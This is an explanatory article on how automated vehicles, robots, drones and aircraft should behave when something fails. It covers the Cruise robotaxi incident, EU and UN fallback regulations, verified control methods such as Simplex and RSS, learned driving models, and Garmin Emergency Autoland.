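At about 9:30 p.m., a woman was crossing against the signal at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. A human-driven Nissan, in the lane to the left of an empty Cruise robotaxi, hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at nearly 19 mph, ran over her and stopped.

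The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its programmed response to a side impact was to pull over out of traffic. The car drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view, but the software did not classify or track them as a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

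Pulling over usually helps because a car left in its lane may be hit again or block the emergency services. In the terms of ISO 23793-1, a shoulder stop usually ends in a safer place than a lane stop. But the rule to pull over depended on an unstated condition, that nobody was under or against the car. The software misidentified the type of collision, so that condition appeared to be met.

A rule can give the right action in nearly every crash and still cause more injuries than it prevents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that staying put on a city street for a few minutes adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a second serious collision, and that one collision in 1,000 leaves a person where the car would injure them by moving. A car that always pulls over does no harm in 999 cases out of 1,000, yet it causes ten times as many serious injuries as it prevents. On a motorway, where ten minutes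 in a lane might carry a 1% risk, moving is safer by the same calculation. In either place, checking for a person adds little risk compared with the harm it can prevent, and if the check is inconclusive on a city street, the car should stay where it is. Whether the car must also help the victim is a separate question about duty.

Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems in November 2023 and changed how the software responds after a collision. In the recall, it estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the current mileage of Waymo's fleet, that would be once every two and a half weeks to six months.

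### What the EU and UN rules require

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval, an official check of the design, before it can sell a vehicle model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the type-approval requirements for the ADS of fully automated vehicles. The vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary of its ODD, or when a failure prevents it from performing the driving task. Passengers must also have a way to request this manoeuvre. The 2019 industry paper, by contrast, does not count the halt after a passenger's emergency stop as a minimal risk condition, because the stop is not a fallback.

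During the manoeuvre, the vehicle must slow to a standstill "in the safest possible place", taking into account the surrounding traffic and the road. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², although the European Commission allows harder braking after a severe failure. At 4 m/s², a stop from 60 mph takes about 90 metres and nearly seven seconds, which gives drivers behind some time to react. The vehicle must also signal what it is doing, for example with its hazard lights. It may move again only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone.

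A developer who implemented only the regulation's rule for accidents could reproduce the error in the Cruise crash. After an accident, the ADS must aim to stop and then aim to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It may not resume normal operation until a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the vehicle is in a safe operational state. The Cruise car did stop and then attempt such a manoeuvre, and the rule does not require a car to check for a person underneath before it moves. The car's behaviour would, however, conflict with other parts of the regulation, such as the requirement to give the highest priority to protecting human life.

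The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left these requirements for the manoeuvre unchanged. It mainly adds rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. A car doing this must go directly to a minimal risk condition if it detects damage or misuse. But if it only appears to have left its ODD, perhaps because its position estimate was briefly wrong, it may continue as soon as it has confirmed that it is still inside, which avoids a needless stop.

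The UN regulation leaves more open. A forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted it in June 2026 (UNECE, 2026). A proposal for the accompanying guidance, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, explains that the requirements establish when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but it could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

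SAE, an engineering standards body, asked for more precision about where a car should stop. Its *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes requiring a car that leaves its operational design domain to aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules. ISO 23793-1, by contrast, accepts that a car may have to break a traffic rule to reduce the risk, for instance by stopping in a lane. Manufacturers have to report some failures to reach a mitigated risk condition, but *ADS* (2026) notes that this duty does not cover a car that reaches one in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place. Cars could therefore regularly stop in unsafe places without this appearing in reports of failed fallbacks.

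### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

According to UNECE's *FRAV status report* (2020), UN drafters called the manoeuvre "minimal risk" rather than "minimum risk" because it depends on road conditions and the best solutions available. "Minimum" would have suggested a fixed lowest level of risk that a car could always reach.

GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025) lists the proposal for the term "mitigated risk condition" under February 2025. By May 2026 the drafters were removing what remained of the older language. One amendment, in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

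The term probably changed from "minimal" to "mitigated" because "minimal" implies that no available option carried less risk. An investigator could dispute that after any stop by pointing to an empty lay-by 200 metres further on. "Mitigated" means only that the car reduced the risk, which is a more realistic description of what a car can achieve when it is damaged or cannot interpret its surroundings. But it is also a weaker standard. A car that brakes to a halt in the middle lane has mitigated the risk of driving blind, even if it could have reached the shoulder. The new term therefore makes it more important for regulators to define an acceptable place to stop.

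### The case for a simple stop

Designers have good reason to prefer a simple stop, since they can verify it. An in-lane stop has a known beginning and end, and it depends on only a few quantities, such as speed, braking force, grip and lane position. Engineers can calculate the stopping distance, test it on a track and repeat the test with parts disabled. They can also guarantee the resources the stop needs. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium suggests that a car capable of about 120 km/h should always keep enough power to make a controlled stop from that speed, and that it should then stay stationary even if the power fails.

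Engineers can't test an improvised action in advance the way they can test a stop, because they don't know what it will be. Improvising also depends on perception and prediction when one of them may have just failed. A car that misjudges a gap and tries to squeeze past an obstacle may do more damage than one that waits behind it. Other drivers can also understand a car that slows in its lane with its hazard lights flashing more easily than one that does something unusual.

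This argument is strong for slow city streets, where a stationary car is in little danger. It is weaker for faster roads, because a test of the manoeuvre can show that the car stops as intended without showing that it should stop there. Planning also does not guarantee a good outcome. The Cruise car carried out a programmed response to a collision that it had wrongly identified.

Brettin and colleagues suggest limiting a vehicle's ODD to places where it can still perform an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre, even after it loses contact with a remote operator. A simple stop could then remain the fallback where it is acceptable. A car that could only stop in its lane would be kept off any motorway where doing so was too dangerous, unless the manufacturer added a better fallback, such as backup sensors and power to reach the next exit.

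This gives engineers time to think the decision through beforehand, but it reduces the service area. It also works only if the stopping places stay as safe as they were when the engineers assessed them. The flooded church car park in Atlanta, for example, was presumably a safe place to pull over in dry weather.

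## How can a vehicle choose a manoeuvre that nobody planned?

A vehicle with nowhere suitable to stop, or too little room to stop, has to work out a manoeuvre in real time. Four methods constrain how the software does this, and each offers a guarantee that holds only if an assumption about the world is true. Driving models that learn from data might cope with scenes no engineer has described, but they offer no guarantee.

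### Brake or swerve at 50 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead. The software takes 0.3 seconds to react, during which the car covers 4.2 metres. After that, tyre grip limits how quickly the car can brake or turn. Assume that the tyres can accelerate the car in any direction at up to 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one, and that full grip is available at once, which is slightly optimistic.

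Braking from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a). To swerve, the car accelerates to one side for the first half of the manoeuvre and to the other side for the second half, so that it ends up pointing straight ahead. Moving y metres sideways like this takes 2√(y/a) seconds. For two metres, that is 1 second on the dry road and 1.26 seconds on the wet one.

| | Dry road | Wet road |
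|---|---|---|
| Distance to stop, including reaction | 16.2 m | 23.5 m |
| Distance to move 2 m sideways, including reaction | 18.1 m | 21.7 m |
| Result of braking | Stops 3.8 m before the obstacle | Hits the obstacle at 21 km/h |
| Result of swerving | Completes the move 1.9 m before the obstacle | Is 1.96 m across on reaching the obstacle |

On the dry road the car should brake, because braking prevents the collision without needing the next lane to be free. On the wet road braking no longer prevents it, but the car is within 4 centimetres of completing the swerve when it reaches the obstacle. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows in proportion to the speed. With these figures, swerving takes less road than stopping at speeds above 58 km/h in the dry and 46 km/h in the wet.

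The car can also brake and steer at once, although both use the same grip. If it uses 4 m/s² for braking on the wet road, 3 m/s² remain for steering (because 3² + 4² = 5²). By the time it reaches the obstacle, it has moved 1.94 metres sideways, almost as far as with a pure swerve, but it is travelling at 29 km/h instead of 50. Neither "always brake" nor "always swerve" would produce this manoeuvre, which is a good reason to let software search through many combinations of braking and steering.

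The answer changes again if a cyclist is riding alongside the car. On the wet road, braking in a straight line means hitting the obstacle at 21 km/h, while any swerve might hit the cyclist. The car should brake if the obstacle is a fallen crate, but if it is a child, physics alone can't determine the choice.

### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that engineers can't verify with a simple one that they can. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the architecture's three components. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives. A safe controller handles dangerous situations, and a runtime monitor decides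 which of the two is in control.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) illustrates this with a ground rover whose safe controller brakes as hard as it can. This prevents a collision if the controller takes over while the braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The states that meet this condition form the controller's recoverable region. At each step, the monitor checks whether the complex controller's next command would keep the rover inside this region, and switches to the safe controller if it would not.

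For example, a rover moving at 2 m/s with brakes that deliver 2 m/s² needs 1 metre to stop. If an obstacle is 1.1 metres away and the complex controller's command is to carry on for another 0.1 seconds, the rover would then be 0.9 metres from the obstacle, too close to stop in time, so the monitor has to switch away from the complex controller now. It can return control to that controller once the system is safe and stable again, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

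The rover is guaranteed not to hit an obstacle, whatever the complex controller does, as long as the figures for the brakes and the distances are right. If loose gravel halves the braking force, the rover needs 2 metres to stop, and the switch comes a metre too late. Moving obstacles require a further assumption. The system in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* predicts where another vehicle could be by assuming that the vehicle will keep its speed and direction for a short time.

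Researchers have tried to relax these conditions. A provably safe backup controller can be difficult to build, so *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) does the checking while the system is running, and proves that the system stays safe even if the backup controller is faulty. *SL1-Simplex* (2020), designed for self-driving cars in unforeseen environments, lets the safe controller switch from a stored model of how the car responds to one it learns while driving. That would help on an unexpectedly slippery road if the car learns the new model in time.

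Simplex can trigger a manoeuvre at a moment nobody planned, but only one that its safe controller was built to perform. If that controller can only brake, then braking is all the car can do when the controller takes over.

### Keeping an escape route open

In contingency planning, a vehicle works out two plans at once that begin with the same action. One continues the trip, and the other leads to safety if something fails. The vehicle takes that first action only if it will still be able to reach safety afterwards. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) develops a version for machines that rely on a neural network to interpret camera images. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which software plans a short way ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again.

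Engineers first choose a recovery set, the states in which the machine can stay safe without the sensor that might fail. For a delivery drone, this could be standing in a field. They also decide how large a perception error counts as normal. At every time step, the software computes an ordinary plan and a fallback plan. For the fallback, it calculates every position the drone could reach, given the possible wind and normal errors. All of these positions must be clear of hazards, and the final ones must lie in the recovery set. If the monitor raises an alarm, the drone follows the fallback plan from the previous step, which still works because both plans began with the action the drone has just taken.

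In one simulation, the drone had to cross a strip of ground where it could not safely land, such as a busy road. It slowed on the near side and crossed only after finding a fallback that reached the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed had to crash-land in the strip.

The method guarantees that

P(safe throughout) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − s,

where δ is the risk that the engineers are willing to tolerate, n is the number of perception failures in the trial runs used to calibrate the monitor, and s measures how much failures in use differ from those in the trials, from 0 for no difference to 1 for nothing in common. With δ = 5%, 99 recorded failures and no difference in conditions, the machine stays safe with a probability of at least 94%. In conditions unlike any in the trials, s can approach 1 and the guarantee becomes worthless. An unspecified hazard can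 create exactly those conditions.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained its neural network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested the system on 900 more. With a risk tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs where it stopped, it would have failed had it continued. The calibration runs included rain, snow and darkness, so these conditions were new only to the network.

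The guarantee also holds only if the remaining sensors are accurate and the recovery set is safe. Standing still is a reasonable recovery state for a taxiing aircraft, but not for a car in rising floodwater.

### A following distance with a proof

Other road users are a large part of what a car can't predict. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) states which of their actions a car must be ready for. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. RSS starts from five rules, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited. Another rule requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, so it may swerve into an empty lane but not into a cyclist.

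For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = [v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)]₊

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might still be accelerating at up to a while it responds. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

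Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 7.2 metres and speeds up to 14.9 m/s. It needs another 27.7 metres to stop. The front car stops in 12.1 metres, so the safe distance is 7.2 + 27.7 − 12.1 = 22.8 metres. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² in the wet, the safe distance rises to about 32 metres.

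When the gap becomes too small, the proof requires the rear car to stop accelerating within the response time and then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A rear-end collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to stop, by the definition of the safe distance. Every dangerous episode, and therefore the whole drive, ends without a collision. The formal verification study *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents theorems for this case and for two cars driving towards each other in one lane. It treats the cases separately because it assumes that a car must stop and change gear before reversing direction.

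The guarantee fails if the front car slows faster than b_max. If it hits a wall and stops instantly, the last term in the formula becomes zero and the safe distance becomes 35 metres. A car following at 23 metres would then have to brake harder than 4 m/s² to avoid a crash. A manufacturer could choose a larger b_max, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an infinite value would mean treating every car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set these values.

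RSS is meant to guarantee that a compliant car will not cause a collision, and that there will be none if everyone complies. A compliant car can still be hit, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop one of them from driving into it. The rules limit what the car may do in relation to each road user, and a planner can choose any path that satisfies all the limits. But deep water is not a road user, so the following-distance formula would not have kept Waymo's robotaxi out of the San Antonio flood.

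### Scoring paths by expected harm

If every path carries some risk, a planner needs a way to compare them. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) defines the risk of a collision as its probability multiplied by its harm. The planner generates many paths and calculates the risk to every road user on each one. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly according to whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk. Within the best level available, it picks the path with the lowest score, follows it for one step and plans again. The score normally combines risk, progress and comfort, but if no path is fully valid, it includes only risk.

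The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and covers only injury to people. It comes from a statistical model fitted to US crash data, and depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change someone's speed. For road user A hit by road user B, that change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car runs into a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding 35 km/h slower in the same direction, the cyclist's speed changes by 33 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. The model also uses separate formulas for people with and without a vehicle around them.

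In the wet-road example, with invented scores, braking is certain to hit the crate, but that collision has a harm score of 0.01, so the risk is 0.01. Swerving has a 30% chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm score of 0.4, so the risk is 0.12. The planner therefore brakes. Without the cyclist, the risk of swerving might be 0.002, and the planner would swerve. How to share risk among people is an ethical question, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave open the weights that determine it.

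The researchers compared their planner with a "selfish" one that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks, their planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The benefit was less clear in the collisions that occurred in the simulations, where their planner and the selfish one did similar harm to other road users. The researchers attribute this to the small number of collisions and inaccuracies in the risk model. The simulated traffic also did not react to the car.

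This method offers the weakest guarantee of the four. If the planner's probabilities and harm scores are right, the chosen path ranks best among those it generated. The study's probabilities accounted only for uncertainty about where other road users would go. To score an unspecified hazard, the planner would need rough estimates of the object's type, weight and movement. If it treats a burning building or a flooded street as empty road, it will underestimate the harm of driving through it.

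### Driving models that reason in words

A model trained on large amounts of text and video might recognise a danger that no engineer put into a formula. NVIDIA, the chip company, has built a family of such models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that takes in camera images, writes a short explanation linking the scene to a driving decision, and produces a path for the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained it on driving data from 25 countries and on 700,000 video segments paired with such explanations.

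NVIDIA tested a driving model with and without explanations. On difficult recorded scenes, explanations reduced the average distance between the best of six predicted paths and the human driver's path from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. In 75 simulated scenarios, the model with explanations left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. In a real car, it took 99 milliseconds to produce a path.

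These results are encouraging but are poor evidence about unplanned manoeuvres. The test data came from places outside the training regions, so the streets were new, but the hazards were not necessarily new. NVIDIA chose the 75 scenarios for their dense traffic. The other road users followed their recorded paths regardless of what the car did. An emergency manoeuvre may well take a car more than 4 metres from its recorded path, but the scoring left out any event in which the car was that far away because the simulated images became unreliable there.

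The explanations can also be wrong. *Alpamayo-R1* notes that a model trained only to imitate them may cite causes that aren't in the scene, or give an explanation that contradicts the path it produces. Further training with rewards improved the agreement between explanation and path by 37%.

Larger models have brought modest gains so far. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), on 913 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. It scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and a predecessor scored 1.37 ± 0.10, so the ranges overlap. The Alpamayo-R1 paper defines this score as the average number of kilometres between events such as leaving the road or coming too close to someone, and 1.5 is low even for difficult scenes.

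A much smaller model, described in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), has since beaten two of the same family, Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, in NVIDIA's simulator. It has 68 million parameters, gives no explanations and trains in under a day. Either reasoning in words contributes little to handling these scenes, or the scenes rarely call for it. KE:SAI's researchers concentrated on a more basic problem. A model can score well in training by copying the car's current speed, because in most recordings that speed barely changes, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The researchers hid the car's speed from the model in the first stage of training so that it had to learn from the images.

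Reasoning models are now fast enough to use in a car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model released in November 2026, takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path. At 50 km/h, a car travels less than 3 metres in that time. Training in simulation, where the model's own driving affected what happened next, improved its performance by 48.9%. To save computing power, the model generates an explanation only when one is needed. This brings back the problem of novelty detection, because the model must first detect that a scene is unusual.

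### Simulated floods and tornadoes

Companies can also simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large, varied collection of videos. The simulator produces matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, road layout or other traffic, partly by typing a description. They can also replay a real drive with the car acting differently. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a drive out of a fire and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The company published no results on how its software drove in these scenes.

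In April, one of Waymo's cars drove into the San Antonio flood, although nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026). The incident shows that being able to simulate a hazard doesn't ensure that the car will handle it. It doesn't prove that the simulations were useless, since NHTSA's recall report doesn't mention them, and still water in a cul-de-sac is a different problem from a flood on a 40 mph road.

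Besides realistic images, such a test needs a simulator that gets the depth of the water and its force on the car right, so that the software can learn when to turn back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised a more general objection in 2017. A simulator may accurately predict the crash rate of one driving program but be wrong about another that behaves oddly, because nobody modelled how people would react to that behaviour. Improvised manoeuvres are likely to raise the same problem.

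A tornado generated in a simulator is no longer an unspecified hazard, but researchers could still use it to test how well a model generalises. They would keep every tornado out of the training data and then measure how the car drives in one. None of the published results for Alpamayo or Waymo's simulator comes from such a test. The nearest equivalent is the test of the taxiing aircraft, whose vision network had no bad weather in its training data.

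### How much a guarantee is worth

Suppose the car in the brake-or-swerve example mistakes the wet road for a dry one. It calculates that it can stop with 3.8 metres to spare, brakes, and hits the obstacle at 21 km/h. Only one number in its calculation was wrong. All verified methods are vulnerable to this kind of error. An unspecified hazard is often worse than a wrong number because the model may leave it out entirely.

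Despite these criticisms, the proofs behind verified methods are useful, because most emergencies on the road involve objects, speeds and stopping distances, even when the object is strange. When a guarantee fails, engineers can also find the wrong assumption and correct it. A learned model may handle a strange scene well, but its developers can't say in advance which scenes it will get wrong.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* combines the two approaches by placing a learned component under a verified monitor. The learned component proposes a path, and the monitor rejects it if the car could no longer stop in time. For hazards that the monitor's model omits, the learned component could be allowed to tighten the limits but never loosen them, for example by marking a flooded lane as an obstacle. A false alarm would then cause delay and perhaps an awkward stop, and a missed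 flood would leave the car no worse off than without the learned component.

This arrangement fails when the cautious action is dangerous. In Waymo's simulated fire, a safe controller that can only brake would stop the car among the flames, and a learned model that can only add restrictions could not override the controller. Engineers could verify a second response, such as backing out the way the car came, but only if they had anticipated the fire.

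## What should robots, drones and ships do when they cannot simply stop?

A stopped car usually stays where it is, but a drone without power falls, a humanoid robot topples over and a ship drifts. Even a factory robot bolted to the floor can keep crushing someone after it stops. For these machines, the fallback often has to be a movement, and someone has to decide in advance which movement and who will bear the risk.

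### Factory and care robots

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 sets requirements for an emergency stop, a protective stop and a normal stop, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*. A person triggers the emergency stop, typically by pressing a red button, while a safety device such as a light curtain triggers the protective stop. The standard also covers monitored standstill, in which the arm keeps its power and a safety function checks that it doesn't move.

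Stopping a robot arm is different from cutting its power. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition of the standard, matches its clauses to EU machinery rules that treat a power failure separately from the various stops. A heavy arm would sag without power, so manufacturers commonly fit brakes that clamp the joints and hold the arm in position when the power fails.

Freezing is the wrong response if the arm has pinned somebody against a table. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, explains that Part 2 of the standard limits the force and pressure of contact with people. Part 2 distinguishes a transient contact, in which the arm pushes someone who can move away, from a quasi-static one, in which it clamps a part of the body that can't escape.

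Suppose a robot arm and the body of the person it touches together behave like a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre (an invented figure). An arm that travels 10 mm after contact presses with 250 N, about the weight of a 25 kg sack, and keeps pressing if its brakes lock. Backing off by 6 mm would reduce the force to 100 N. A short retreat along the path the arm has just taken is a reasonable default because that space was empty a moment earlier, but the arm could hit a colleague who has since reached in behind it. Someone could also release the brakes by hand, though an arm carrying a heavy part might then sag onto the person underneath.

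How a robot should respond depends on the workplace. ISO (2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine because others will fit its tool and choose its task. The manufacturer supplies the stop functions, and the company that installs the robot has to work out where the arm could trap someone and how colleagues would free them.

ISO 10218 excludes healthcare, service and consumer robots. Another standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots and also provides for protective and emergency stops. These robots may be supporting a person's weight when something goes wrong. If a robot is lifting a patient out of bed, cutting the power could drop the patient, and freezing would leave them hanging. Lowering the patient back onto the bed is usually better, but it requires working motors and enough reserve power to finish.

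### Robots that fall over

The engineering association IEEE (2025) notes in a report on humanoids that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power makes it collapse.

A rough model of a falling humanoid robot is a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall that pivots at the feet. In this model, a robot leaning by 5 degrees when its power fails hits the floor about 1.2 seconds later, and its head lands at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). A real robot's knees and hips would buckle, so it would probably land closer to its feet, but a person standing next to it would have very little time to get away.

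The robot could instead sit, kneel or lie down before it cuts the power. Boston Dynamics' programming tools for Spot, its four-legged robot, include one stop command that cuts motor power immediately and another that lets the robot settle on the ground first. A controlled descent needs little energy. A robot that draws 1 kilowatt for three seconds uses less than 1 watt-hour, under a thousandth of the capacity of a 1 kilowatt-hour battery, so engineers could easily keep that much in reserve.

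However, the descent depends on the same joints, sensors and balance software that may have just failed. It also takes time, and if someone presses the emergency stop because the robot is crushing a hand, three more seconds of movement could make the injury worse. A sensibly designed robot would sit down if its balance control still works and cut the power if it doesn't, but it would need a way to detect whether the balance control is working.

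Designers do not yet have a finished standard to guide this choice. According to the proposal for one, published by BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial robots that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. By June 2026, a committee draft was out for consultation. A project to adopt the standard in Europe started in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

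Even when finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that the public can't freely enter, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. For now the manufacturer chooses the fallback, while users bear the risk of injury and damage from falls, as *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* points out.

### Drones with people underneath

A common emergency for a drone is losing the radio link to its pilot. The manufacturer programs the possible responses, and the operator usually selects one before take-off. The EU's product rules for small drones (Delegated Regulation 2019/945) require several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. Several responses could meet this requirement, and each puts different people at risk.

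| Response | What the drone does | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hover and wait | Holds its position in case the link returns | People directly below, once the battery runs low |
| Return to home | Climbs to a preset height and flies back to its take-off point | People and other aircraft along the route |
| Land nearby | Heads for a site chosen in advance or from camera images | Anyone at the site whom the map or camera missed |
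| Terminate the flight | Cuts its motors, perhaps with a parachute | People underneath or downwind |

The chance that a falling drone hits someone is roughly the number of people per square metre multiplied by the area it strikes. If that area is 5 m² and everyone is outdoors, the chance is 2% in a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre and 0.01% over farmland with 20.

Now suppose that a damaged drone has a 1% chance of falling on its way home. If it is over the town for the whole flight, terminating the flight immediately carries a 2% risk of hitting someone, while flying home carries a 0.02% risk (1% of 2%), which is 100 times lower. If the drone is over farmland and must cross the town to get home, flying home still carries a risk of about 0.02%, but terminating immediately carries only 0.01%. Termination then halves the risk, although it wrecks the drone. Regulators have good reason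 to have a say in the choice, because the operator pays for the drone but strangers bear the risk of the flight home.

A gentle landing in the field would be better than either, if the drone can still manage one. The drone needs up-to-date information, since a sports ground that looks empty on a map may be hosting a match. A parachute softens the impact but makes the landing point less certain. A drone descending under one at 5 m/s from 100 metres, in a wind of 8 m/s, drifts 160 metres.

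Software can also switch to a fallback while the link is working. The standards body ASTM (2021) describes an architecture for this, called run-time assurance, in its standard F3269. The architecture is much like Simplex, with a "recovery function" as the safe controller. The standard includes one example for avoiding collisions with the ground and another for an autopilot based on machine learning.

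An aircraft about to hit a hillside can climb, but a failing drone over a crowd has no obvious recovery because every option ends with it on the ground somewhere. Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA flight tests of software that helps with this problem. During the flight, it tracked risks such as loss of control and closeness to buildings, evaluated the available contingencies, and commanded manoeuvres in response to hazards. Choosing a response in flight is better than fixing one before take-off, because the safest option can change within a minute as the drone crosses from a field into a town.

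### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, designed Emergency Autoland to land small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. Regulators first certified it in May 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft now have it, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, or after a sustained automatic descent that follows a loss of cabin pressure.

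Autoland first levels the wings and holds the aircraft's speed, or climbs if high ground is nearby, while it selects an airport. EASA's *Emergency Autoland* explains that the system considers only airports with a published satellite-guided approach. It also weighs factors such as distance, runway length, wind and fuel. It steers around high ground and bad weather, and announces its plans to the passengers and air traffic control. At the airport it lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. Garmin has it stop on the runway so that emergency crews can reach the people on board immediately.

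When Emergency Autoland is landing an aircraft, everyone else has to keep out of its way. *Emergency Autoland Overview*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns that the system may land against the flow of traffic, will not change its route when controllers ask, and cannot detect people or equipment on the runway. It also cannot break off a landing and try again, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. If a maintenance truck is on the runway, controllers therefore have to get it removed before the aircraft lands.

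Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in circumstances different from those Garmin had planned for. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks and remained conscious, according to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). Autoland engaged anyway, and they decided not to cancel it. The operator's reasons included cloud, mountains, icing, the unexplained loss of pressure and the system's all-or-nothing design.

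The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. On the way, it broadcast a false radio message that its pilot was incapacitated. One of the pilots said they could transmit only on the emergency frequency, and the FAA said the pilot had lost communication with controllers (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*). The tower closed the airport to other aircraft and could not tell a waiting pilot when it would reopen.

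Garmin had assumed that nobody on board would be able to fly, which helped it get the system certified. Automatic landing systems on airliners need double or triple redundancy, and the safety target for airliners is at most one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Garmin argued that a less reliable system was acceptable because an aircraft without a working pilot would otherwise probably crash, and US and European regulators generally agreed.

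The argument is sound, but it doesn't apply to an aircraft with capable pilots. Suppose Autoland fails once in 1,000 uses. If the pilots are unconscious, it reduces the risk of a crash from nearly 100% to 0.1%. If two alert pilots would crash once in 10,000 such flights, leaving Autoland on makes a crash ten times as likely. The King Air's pilots may still have chosen well, since they didn't know what had failed and faced icing over mountains. But the flight manual limits the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, and the FAA said it was investigating.

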